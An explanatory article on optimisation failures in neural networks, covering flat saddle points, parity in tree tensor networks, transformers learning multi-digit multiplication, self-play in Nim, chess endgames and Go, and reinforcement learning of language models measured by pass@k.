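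The loss landscape can be calculated exactly for two units without biases (the constants that shift each unit's boundary), assuming unlimited data and output weights that are always optimal. If both teacher units add to the output, every student finds the solution. If one adds and the other subtracts, some students end with both units copying the same teacher unit and neither copying the other. The wider the angle between the teacher's units, the fewer starting points lead to this failure.

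This calculation suggests that minimally dissimilar teachers should be easy to learn, but the experiments found the opposite. The results seem to differ because the simplified model omits out-of-bounds minima, since unlimited Gaussian data has no edge. In larger networks trained on finite data, minimally dissimilar teachers caused more out-of-bounds failures, while maximally dissimilar ones caused more interior failures.

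Raising the learning rate for the output weights, or lowering it for the biases, increased the success rate for all three groups. Neither change alters the loss landscape, so some of the failures came from the path training took through it.

### How flat a saddle point can be

Escaping a saddle point can take so long that training may as well be stuck. In a deep linear network with one weight per layer, the output for input 1 is the product of n weights. If the target is 1, the loss is ½(1 − product)². When every weight equals 0.1, the slope for each weight is

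−(1 − 0.1ⁿ) × 0.1ⁿ⁻¹

For n = 2 this is about −0.1, and for n = 10 about −10⁻⁹. With a learning rate of 0.1, two weights grow from 0.1 to above 0.5 in 19 steps. Ten weights take about 125 million steps, although neither landscape has bad local minima.

The cause is the saddle point where all the weights are zero. Moving all n weights from 0 to a small value ε lowers the loss by about εⁿ. For n = 2 the landscape curves downwards in that direction, and theorists call such a saddle point strict. For n = 10 the landscape has no curvature at that point, and the loss falls only once all ten weights have moved. Furman and colleagues note that known guarantees of fast escape cover only strict saddle points.

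Training speed also depends heavily on the starting point. If all ten weights start at 0.9, the slope along each weight is about −0.25 and training is fast. So a degenerate saddle point (one that isn't strict) slows training only if the weights start or pass near it.

### Tree tensor networks

Neither of the two reassuring theorems explains why training fails on parity. Deep linear networks can't represent parity, and the result for very wide networks covers only the training loss. Furman and colleagues therefore chose tree tensor networks, which can represent parity compactly but are still simple enough to analyse.

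A deep linear network passes its data along a chain, whereas a node in a tree tensor network can multiply the outputs of several nodes below it. The simplest such node takes two numbers x and y and outputs wxy, where w is a weight. The output is linear in either input when the other is fixed, but not in both together.

This is enough to compute with logic gates. The number pair (1, 0) represents the bit 0, and (0, 1) represents the bit 1. A node that receives the pairs (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁) and outputs another pair has eight weights. With suitable weights of 0 and 1, it becomes one of these gates:

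- AND: (a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, a₁b₁)
- XOR, the parity of two bits: (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀)

For the formula "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", two AND nodes feed an OR node. On the input 1110, the first AND node outputs (0, 1), the second outputs (1, 0), and the OR node outputs (0, 1), which means "true". Such trees can compute any logical formula in which each variable appears at most once. Parity is such a formula, and for 64 bits it needs 63 XOR nodes with 504 weights in total. The statistical-query theorem therefore applies to tree tensor networks as well as to ordinary networks.

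Even so, Furman and colleagues prove that suboptimal local minima aren't what makes parity hard in this model. Their main theorem is that, if the network can represent the target, every minimum-norm local minimum of the squared loss averaged over all inputs is a global minimum with zero loss. This holds for both easy and hard targets.

A setting of the weights has minimum norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. For example, 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.25 × 1 both equal 0.25, but the sums of squares are 0.5 and about 1.06, so only the first pair has minimum norm. If the weights have minimum norm at the start of training, they stay minimum-norm throughout, at least in the idealised case of infinitely small steps. Adding a penalty on large weights also pushes them towards minimum-norm settings.

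Without this condition, a weaker result holds. From any setting that doesn't compute the target, there is a continuous path to a lower loss that never goes uphill. But gradient descent may not be able to follow it. In the stuck ReLU network from the first section, for example, the path is flat while w₁ rises from −1 to 0, and the loss falls only after that.

Furman and colleagues show that bad local minima can appear if the theorem's assumptions are relaxed arbitrarily. A tree also can't use an intermediate result twice, as ordinary networks routinely do. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ordinary networks are free of bad local minima, and the ReLU examples show that some have them. It does show that a function can be infeasible to learn for reasons other than bad local minima.

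### The saddle point in parity

If a tree tensor network has zero gradient at a point that isn't a global minimum, some connections carry less information there than they could. The network then behaves like a smaller one, much as a deep linear network does when it has learned only part of its target.

For parity, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every weight is ½. They describe it as having "halfway" learned the target, but its output is (½, ½) for every input, which is no better than a coin toss. They prove that this is a saddle point and that moving a small distance ε away from it can lower the loss by at most a constant times

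ε^(n/2 + 1)

The exponent follows from the structure of the tree. The n bits enter at n/2 bottom nodes, two bits each. The output's remaining error is exactly the parity pattern, which has zero correlation with any function that ignores even one bit, so the loss can fall only if all the bottom nodes start passing on information about their bits. The top node also has to change, because at first it gives both answers the same weight. So n/2 + 1 nodes must change at once, and if each changes by ε, the loss falls by an amount at most proportional to ε^(n/2 + 1).

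For 64 bits, a change of 0.1 in each node can lower the loss by at most a constant times 10⁻³³. If the target were just the first bit, changing only the six nodes between that bit and the output could lower the loss in proportion to ε⁶. The same starting point is therefore far flatter for the original target than for the first bit alone. In deep linear networks, by contrast, flatness depends mainly on depth.

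This result doesn't prove that the saddle point makes parity hard to learn. It describes the landscape around one point but doesn't show that training passes near it. The theorem also leaves the constant unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate the number of training steps. The calculation concerns the parity of all n bits, whereas the statistical-query theorem is about finding an unknown subset of them. Furman and colleagues conjecture that other hard targets produce similar saddle points.

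### Do practical targets have an easier way down?

Training succeeds on many practical tasks, so their targets must have some property that parity lacks. In the January 2026 post *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman proposed that training works like a search for simple programs that explain the data, and that simpler programs lie on the way to more complex ones. A program here is a solution built from small parts, each handling only a few inputs. Gradient descent could then build a complex program step by step, without searching through all possible programs.

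He distinguishes the function a network computes from the weights that compute it. The squared loss is a bowl-shaped function of the network's outputs. If the outputs move 10% of the way from a 50/50 prediction towards the correct parity, the loss falls by 19%, and it keeps falling all the way to the target. But small changes to the weights may not be able to move the outputs in that direction, and at the saddle point for parity they hardly can. If practical targets consist of parts that are useful on their own, learning each part should lower the loss and make the next one learnable, as in the staircase functions of the previous section.

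The evidence for this comes mostly from looking inside trained networks. The post describes an image classifier whose dog-head detector draws on earlier detectors for eyes, snouts and fur, which other detectors can also use. This fits the idea of building up a program from parts. But researchers have found examples this clean in only a few networks, and they can't tell from a finished circuit whether its parts formed in that order or whether each one lowered the loss when it appeared. Furman calls this part of his argument speculative. No one has yet defined which programs count as neighbours, so we can't use the hypothesis to predict how long a network will take to learn a given target.

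One commenter on *Deep learning as program synthesis* argued that simplicity can't fully explain how well networks generalise, because the choice of architecture and the use of altered copies of training examples also affect it. Another objected that better accuracy seems to need exponentially more computing power, so the method works only as long as laboratories can afford it. If so, the search may be far less efficient than the hypothesis suggests, even if it finds programs.

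A reader with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory complained that the term already has an established meaning. After Furman clarified his thesis, the reader found it almost obvious and asked what else networks could be doing. The reader expected networks to find a fairly simple solution but not the simplest one. On that view, training would not find the best algorithm the architecture can represent, even if the hypothesis is right.

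Another exchange was about whether simplicity is a property of the function or of the program. One commenter pointed out that how well a network handles new inputs depends only on the function it computes. Furman replied that training depends on the weights as well. The two-weight network from the first section illustrates his point. It outputs zero for every input with weights (1, 0) and also with (−1, 0), so it computes the same function with both. But on the example with input 2 and answer 6, the slope for the second weight is −12 at (1, 0), so training starts immediately. At (−1, 0) that slope is 0, and training never starts.

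A commenter called Mixa objected that gradient descent struggles to find the compact solutions to some problems, such as sparse parity and the parity of sloping lines. Furman agreed that this is a substantial gap in the comparison with an ideal program search. Such a search could consider every setting of the weights without needing a downhill path between them, so it would also find the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography, which SGD would practically never find.

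Furman added that SGD, unlike the ideal search, can be history-dependent, because what a network learns early affects what it can learn next. If simpler programs lead to more complex ones, the order in which a network learns them could help determine which solution it ends up with.

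## Multi-digit multiplication: a transformer that holds the solution only if trained a certain way

A small transformer can multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps, but it may not learn to do so from examples of problems and answers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained the same network in two ways. It got about 1% of products right when trained only on problems and answers. It got 100% right when training began with worked solutions and the researchers then removed the steps a few symbols at a time.

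### Why the middle digits are hard

Schoolbook multiplication works column by column. For 12 × 34, the columns from right to left are:

- Units: 2 × 4 = 8, so write 8 and carry 0.
- Tens: 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
- Hundreds: 1 × 3 = 3, plus the carried 1 makes 4, so write 4.

The answer is 408. Bai and colleagues track what they call the running sum, which is the total in each column, including the carry. Here the running sums are 8, 10 and 4. The last digit of each running sum goes into the answer and the rest is carried, so the carry is all that later columns need from earlier ones.

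With four-digit numbers, the thousands column adds four products, and its carry depends on six more. For 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the column sums, including carries, are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4 from right to left. The thousands digit is the 9 in 49, a sum that depends on all eight digits of the problem. The outer digits are easier. The units digit needs only one product, and the leading digits of the two numbers usually give a good estimate of the answer's first digit, as 8,000 × 5,000 = 40 million does here.

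Knowing only part of a middle column doesn't help much. Suppose the digits are random and a network knows the carry and all the products in a column except one. The missing product ends in 0 about 27% of the time, so the network's best guess at the answer digit is right that often. With two products missing, the best guess is right about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for a blind guess. Multiplication is therefore easier for gradient descent than parity, where knowing only some of the bits doesn't improve the guess at all, but most of the gain in accuracy still comes only when the network knows the last products.

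### Removing the written steps in stages

Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before the answer. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a way to train a network to do these steps internally. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 and 360. The network writes digits in reverse order, so it first learns to produce "8 4 + 0 6 3" and then the answer, "8 0 4". Each later stage removes one symbol from the start of the steps, so the network next starts at "4 + 0 6 3". After six removals, it has to output "8 0 4" immediately.

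With this method, GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 117 million weights, got 99% of nine-by-nine-digit products right. With ordinary training, it got none right. On seven-digit numbers, accuracy fell when Deng and colleagues removed symbols twice as fast, removed them from the end instead of the beginning, or let the optimiser keep its running averages of past gradients after each removal. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method, in which a network is trained using the internal states of a teacher that writes out its steps. With that method, GPT-2 Small reached 97% accuracy on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones.

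Bai and colleagues applied staged removal to a much smaller transformer, with two layers of four attention heads each and random starting weights. They used 80,800 four-by-four-digit products and removed eight symbols after each pass through the data. After 13 passes, the network got all 1,000 test products right. The ordinary run, with the same products and learning rate, levelled off after 13 passes with about 1% of products and 81% of individual digits correct, and was no better after 60. Ordinary training did no better on a network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer.

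The ordinary network also got only about 1% of its *training* products right, so its failure was optimisation error, as defined in the first section, rather than a failure to generalise. The last stage of the successful run used the same problems, answers and loss as the ordinary run, and differed only in its starting weights, which the earlier stages had produced. Good weights therefore exist for the ordinary loss, and whether training reached them depended on the network's earlier training.

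*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that staged removal works for learning parity, though for a modified transformer.

### How the successful network multiplies

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position in its input and output. An attention head updates the hidden state at one position with information from other positions, mostly earlier ones, and its weights determine which positions it uses.

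In the successful network, each first-layer head typically draws on just two digits, one from each number. At the current position, it stores a weighted sum of the vectors that represent the two digits, not their product. Later parts of the network can compute the product from this sum.

The hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015 depends on 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, plus the carry from the tens. First-layer heads store these digit pairs, and the pairs that determine the carry, while the network processes the second number and produces the first answer digits. Two second-layer heads then attend to six of these positions to retrieve the stored information. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching and retrieving. Each pair needs only a short path through the network, even though the answer depends on many digits.

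Two tests support this account. When the researchers changed one digit of the problem, the successful network's scores for the middle answer digits changed wherever they should, while the ordinary network's scores failed to change in some of those cases. A linear formula also recovered the running sum far more accurately from the successful network's hidden states than from the ordinary network's. The account is still incomplete. For example, Bai and colleagues could not say for certain how the product of the two units digits reaches the hundreds column.

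### Where ordinary training stalls

In the ordinary run, the network quickly learned the units, the tens and the first digit of the answer, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the first digit. Their loss stayed flat even though all the remaining error, and therefore the gradient, came from them.

Bai and colleagues then tested whether the running sum was the missing ingredient. They attached a linear readout to two second-layer heads and trained it to output the running sum at each answer digit. The new loss was

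usual loss + λ × average of (readout − running sum)²

where λ sets the weight of the extra term. For 8331 × 5015, the readout's targets are the eight running sums listed above. With this addition, the same two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written steps. It learned the middle digits last, and its heads formed a similar pattern of caching and retrieving, although one head drew on all the necessary digits at once.

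Like the intermediate labels for parity, this remedy requires someone to know a useful intermediate result in advance. But it shows that the network doesn't need to be trained on full written solutions.

### Is the plateau a local minimum?

Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a local optimum. Their evidence shows a plateau, which a flat saddle point could also produce. A saddle point is plausible here because partial knowledge of a column reduces the loss only slightly.

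The gradients on the middle digits don't show whether the network has reached a minimum. At a minimum where some error remains, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients from individual batches generally aren't. Measuring the average gradient and the curvature of the loss could show whether the network is at a minimum, but Bai and colleagues report neither. Sixty passes through the data also don't justify the claim in UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* that the network stays stuck however long it trains.

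Ordinary training also does much better in other set-ups. Deng and colleagues report 29% accuracy on four-digit numbers for GPT-2 Small. It had 12 layers, like Bai and colleagues' larger network, but started from pretrained weights and saw ten times as many examples. Deng and colleagues also cite results for MathGLM, a model trained for arithmetic, which reached 80% with 100 million weights and 95% with 2 billion. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but their results show that ordinary training does not always fail on four-digit products.

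### A space between the digits

The most striking contrary result is in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026). Satariyan, Cousin and Biau trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit products without written steps or an auxiliary loss. Accuracy was again 1% when the problems were written in the usual compact form. With a space between neighbouring digits, the three seeds reached 89%, 80% and 78%.

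The network again learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last, but it now learned most of the middle ones too. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because a transformer predicts each symbol from the position before it. In the compact format, that position also has to represent its own digit, but when it holds a space, it can be used just to compute the next digit.

They checked this by taking the hidden state at the space before the thousands digit in one problem and inserting it into another. The two problems had different carries but, in nearly all cases, the same column total before the carry. When they inserted the state after the fifth layer, the network output the digit implied by the inserted carry 84% of the time. So the network uses these positions for the carry, or at least for the column total that includes it.

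This result shows that training can succeed without worked solutions or running sums. It doesn't prove that the free position is the reason, because spaces also give the network more positions at which to compute, and Satariyan and colleagues haven't yet separated the two effects. They also ran the compact format only once. Because the spaces change the network's computation, the result can't show whether Bai and colleagues' network would have escaped its plateau with more training.

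Other changes to the format and training data also help. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) reports 99.9% accuracy with a tiny transformer after several changes, including reversing the answers and starting training with shorter numbers. Writing out the steps does not guarantee success, however. A tiny transformer in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) mastered addition and subtraction this way but still got no multiplication problems right after 100,000 training steps.

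Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication seems to need distant digits only because researchers write the numbers in a line. Wei put the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid and trained a network with 321 weights to repeatedly apply one rule that updates each cell using only its neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network got every product right in tests of up to 4,096 bits.

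That is much closer to the schoolbook algorithm than a network that handles only four-digit numbers. But Wei's network was given the digit products and trained on the correct next state of the grid, which is even more help than a running sum. Transformers trained on the same grid also learned single steps perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat them on larger grids. The result supports his point that layout matters, but not the idea that ordinary training on answers would find the general algorithm.

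### Large language models without written steps

In Deng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 got 4% of four-digit products right when it had to answer directly. Recent large models do far better. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports 33.2% for GPT-5.2, 71.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 98.5% for GPT-5.5, with ten solved examples in the prompt. Some of these services might reason in ways that outsiders can't see, but Qwen3.5-397B, whose weights are public, still reached 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves.

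Small models still struggle with multi-digit multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) had several of them answer directly. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of three-by-three-digit products right, and Gemma 4 E2B got 0.8% of three-by-four-digit products right. In the tens column, 92.7% of Qwen's wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most of its wrong digits were off by one, as if the carry had been slightly wrong.

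Models can multiply much longer numbers when they can write out their working. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by sanand0 (2025, updated June 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their answers right, on problems of up to nine digits by nine.

Transformers can multiply four-digit numbers without visible steps, as the best large models do when they answer directly. But these models may not have learned how from ordinary training on problems and answers. Their training data probably contain many worked calculations, and their developers don't publish enough detail to show which part of the training made the difference.

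## Games with known perfect play: Nim, chess endgames and Go

For some games, mathematics or exhaustive calculation gives the best move in every position, so researchers can count how often a trained network departs from perfect play.

The networks in the earlier sections learned from examples that someone supplied, whereas game-playing programs like DeepMind's AlphaZero generate their own by playing against themselves. Such a program may make mistakes because the correct rule is hard for gradient descent to learn, because self-play rarely reaches the relevant positions, or because the network's architecture is unsuited to the computation.

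### How self-play training works

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and gives two outputs. The policy is a probability for each legal move, and the value is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that is new to the search, and the network's value then serves as the score for that line. At every position on the way, the search picks the move with the highest

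Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average score of earlier simulations that tried the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that tried the move, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term is a bonus for moves that have a high probability under the policy and that few simulations have tried.

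After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays one of the moves it visited most. After the game, training pushes the policy towards the search's visit counts and the value towards the result. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better targets.

This loop can fail to start. Early in training both sides play badly, so a player often loses from a winning position, and the position gets the wrong label. A bad policy can also keep the search from trying good moves. With c = 1, an untried move with P = 0.01 has a bonus of 0.1 after 100 simulations, but a move with P = 0.0001 reaches that bonus only after a million.

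### The winning rule in Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

The winning move in Nim depends on the nim-sum, which is the exclusive-or of the heap sizes written in binary. Each column with an odd number of ones gives 1, and each column with an even number gives 0. If the nim-sum isn't zero, the player to move can force a win by making it zero.

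Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. Only the middle column has an odd number of ones, so the nim-sum is 010. Only the heap of 3 has a one in that column, so the winning move is to take two counters from it, reducing 011 to 001. This leaves 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of zero. The opponent's next move changes one heap and therefore at least one column, so the nim-sum is no longer zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who restores zero on every turn eventually takes the last counter.

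Each binary digit of the nim-sum is the parity of that digit across the heap sizes. If no heap has more than one counter, the rule depends only on whether the number of remaining heaps is odd. Networks can represent the rule. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network that plays Nim perfectly without a lookup table, using directly programmed weights.

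### What self-play learned about Nim

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on three Nim boards. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the next added a heap of 11, and the largest also had a heap of 13. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads its input one symbol at a time, and the search used 50 to 100 simulations per move. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the work, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*.

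With five heaps, the policy chose winning moves far more often than random play would. Its advantage was smaller with six heaps and almost gone with seven. The value network distinguished winning from losing positions with 90% accuracy for five heaps, a little over 60% for six and about 50% for seven.

The policy results are better evidence than the 90% accuracy, because a network that always answered "winning" would also score 90% across all possible positions with five heaps. Only 384 of those 3,840 positions have a nim-sum of zero, which makes them losing. On random positions with six or seven heaps, always answering "winning" would be right more than 92% of the time. Zhou and Riis treat 50% as the level of guessing, which is correct only if half of the test positions were losing, and they don't mention balancing them.

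Even with seven heaps, the program kept getting better at beating its earlier versions until it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in every position. A champion can steer the game towards positions it knows. With one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, for example, a player can memorise the winning first move without learning parity.

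In the five-heap program's starting position, the policy gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which removes the heap of 9. When the heap of 7 had only 5 counters left, the only winning move was to take 7 from the heap of 9, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking 8. The search tried the winning move about once in 65,536 simulations and still didn't choose it after more than four million. In a six-heap position, the policy also preferred a losing move but gave it only 47.4%. The search found the winning move in that position within 65,536 simulations.

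### Why the Nim program fails

Zhou and Riis blame the difficulty of learning parity, which self-play makes worse by producing wrong labels. They tested this explanation with two control experiments on the five-heap board.

In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables for the policy and the value and changed nothing else. A table learns the right move only for positions that self-play visits. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. Self-play therefore visited most five-heap positions often enough to teach the right move, and the network's extra errors had some other cause.

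This doesn't explain the much worse failure with seven heaps. Zhou and Riis mention updating the network with data from 100 games of self-play. If that is the number per round, 500 rounds of games lasting about 10 moves give 500,000 visits to the 3,840 five-heap positions, or about 130 each. With seven heaps, games last about 16 moves, which gives around 800,000 visits for 645,120 positions. Since many of those visits repeat early positions, the program probably never saw many of the others. A lookup table would also do badly there, so the larger board requires the network to generalise from the positions it has seen.

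The second control changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, to make one's supply last. The same network learned this within ten rounds of training. That makes a bug in the program or an unreadable input format unlikely, but it's weak evidence that parity in particular was the obstacle, because almost any other strategy would be harder to learn than one this simple.

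Neither control tests the architecture, because the successful and unsuccessful networks were both LSTMs. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that an LSTM is sensitive to the order of the heaps, even though that order doesn't matter in Nim, and they leave other architectures to future work.

Changing the input seems to help. *NIM*, a web page about Riis's later work, compares a model given only the current position with one also given the previous position. The first stays near chance, while the second can learn a local rule for restoring the nim-sum to zero. Suppose a player has just left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. The nim-sum was zero, so it is now the exclusive-or of 5 and 2, which is 7. Reducing the 4 to 3 cancels this, because the exclusive-or of 4 and 3 is also 7. The player doesn't have to look at the heap of 1, or at any other heaps that might be there. The rule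 works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, so it helps a winning player stay ahead but doesn't evaluate an unfamiliar position.

### Chess endgames

Endgame tablebases give the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, though chess as a whole is unsolved. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so choosing a slower win was not a mistake. They included only positions in which at least one legal move would be a mistake.

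In her master's thesis of the same name, Haque (2021) extended the tests to five pieces. These are the error rates for a strong version of the network, first when it played its policy's favourite move and then with search:

| Pieces on the board | Positions tested | Network alone | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 54,031 | 0.009% | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 20.6 million | 0.23% | 0.003% | 0.0004% |
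| Five | 830,716 | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.028% |

The five-piece figures come from a sample of a single endgame (king, queen and rook against king and queen), which Haque chose partly because it is difficult, so they don't show how much an extra piece matters in general.

More training helped. An early version, trained for 60 updates, made mistakes in about 10% of the four-piece positions without search and 0.8% with a search of 400 simulations. The strong network without search was more accurate than the early one with search. In seven-heap Nim, by contrast, training hardly improved the choice of moves.

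The remaining errors may occur because self-play rarely visits some positions. Haque and colleagues grouped positions by their distance from checkmate and found that the network alone made more mistakes in groups with few positions, even when checkmate was close. With search, the mistakes occurred only far from checkmate. But the number of positions in a tablebase is only a rough guide to how often they come up in self-play, and they list counting positions in the training games as future work. Adding more of the rare positions to training would be a more direct test, since the errors should then disappear if rarity is the cause.

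Some mistakes may involve parity. Zhou and Riis built a chess position in which the pawn moves work like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing move and 20.7% to the winning one, although the search corrected this after a few simulations. One constructed position can't show how many ordinary endgame errors have this cause.

The effect of architecture is harder to judge because none of these studies trained two architectures on the same chess games. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) compared Leela's deep network with the shallow, four-layer network in Stockfish, another leading chess program. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, against 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. Stockfish did better in the three-piece endgames and most of the five-piece ones, while Leela did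 better in most of the four-piece ones. The networks differ in training as well as architecture, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

The architecture probably doesn't prevent perfect play in the simplest chess endgames. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* also reports feed-forward networks that play perfectly with king and rook or king and queen against a lone king. But these networks read out precomputed distances to checkmate, so they are closer to a lookup table than to the compact rule for Nim.

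### When search hides the network's errors

AlphaZero's use of search may leave its network imperfect. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), AlphaZero achieved optimal results with search in a game that ends in a tie under perfect play, but did considerably worse with its policy alone. The thesis argues that the policy only has to be good enough for the search to correct it, so the policy never learns a general rule for choosing moves. An agent trained with a different method, VISA-VIS, also played optimally with search but had a much stronger policy. This suggests that at least some of AlphaZero's policy errors came from its training method rather than the game.

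Search can also make a good policy worse if the value network misjudges the positions that follow. In one of Haque's five-piece examples, Leela chose a winning move with up to 36 simulations, switched to a move that only draws with more, and returned to a winning move only after about 80,000. Zhou and Riis describe another position in which Leela had still not found a forced checkmate in five moves after more than a million simulations. They note that a conventional chess program, which works through the possible replies systematically, would typically find it almost at once.

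### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Go is too complex for anyone to compute perfect play in a full game, but a program that repeatedly loses in the same way isn't playing perfectly. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. Strong programs have misjudged some cyclic groups, in which the stones form a closed loop.

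*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found a weakness in KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learned by self-play, by training an adversary program solely to beat it. The adversary won even when KataGo used ten million simulations per move. An expert Go player who co-wrote the paper learned the method and beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the weakness is not specific to one training run.

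KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by training the program on more of these positions. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games began from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions of the problem.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then tested the retrained networks against new adversaries. One still used cyclic groups and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, which had 65,536 simulations per move. Another exploited a different weakness and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network, but that network had only 512 simulations per move, and the attack worked less well against deeper search. More than a year of retraining had not made KataGo safe from either kind of attack.

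Adding cyclic groups to the training games did not solve the problem, which suggests that their absence from self-play was not the only cause. But the added games were a tiny share of the total, and a limited set of starting positions may not cover the many forms that such groups can take. A fairer test would add more of these games and vary their starting positions more.

Alternatively, the correct judgement may be hard to learn however many examples the network sees. Training a network directly on a large, varied set of correctly labelled cyclic groups would test this without relying on self-play to find them. The architecture could also contribute, because networks like KataGo's combine information mainly from neighbouring points, and recognising a loop may require following it all the way round. Researchers can test that by training a different type of network on the same games and then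 training a new adversary against it. If the new network misjudges the same groups, the architecture is probably not the main cause.

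## Reinforcement learning of language models: solutions that are never sampled

AlphaZero's search usually finds better moves than its network would play alone, so the network can learn from moves better than its own. Reinforcement learning of language models usually has no such search. The model writes complete answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If the model never writes a correct answer, training can't reinforce one, even if the same network with different weights would solve the problem easily.

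### How a model learns from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict text. For each problem, the model samples a group of answers, each with its own chain of thought. An answer earns a reward of 1 if its final result is correct, or if it is a program that passes all its tests, and 0 otherwise. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard algorithm, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

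advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of those rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.26.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards give no gradient. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an optimisation dead zone, because it contains exactly the problems the model can't yet solve.

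If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is about 81% for p = 0.1 and about 1.6% for p = 0.001. Even if training returns to a problem with p = 0.001 20 times, there is a 73% chance that the model never writes a correct answer.

A single success could give a useful gradient here, unlike with parity, where the gradient is almost uninformative. However, the model has to produce that success first.

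### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For one problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and a benchmark score is the average over all its problems. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked from the n include a correct one:

1 − (number of ways to pick k of the n − c wrong answers) / (number of ways to pick k of all n)

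Training can raise a model's pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The base model has the higher pass@k from k = 7 onwards.

### Base models overtake their trained versions

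Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school problems (GSM8K) to the AIME, a difficult American competition. The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at k in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 points higher at k = 128. Results were similar on programming and on problems with pictures.

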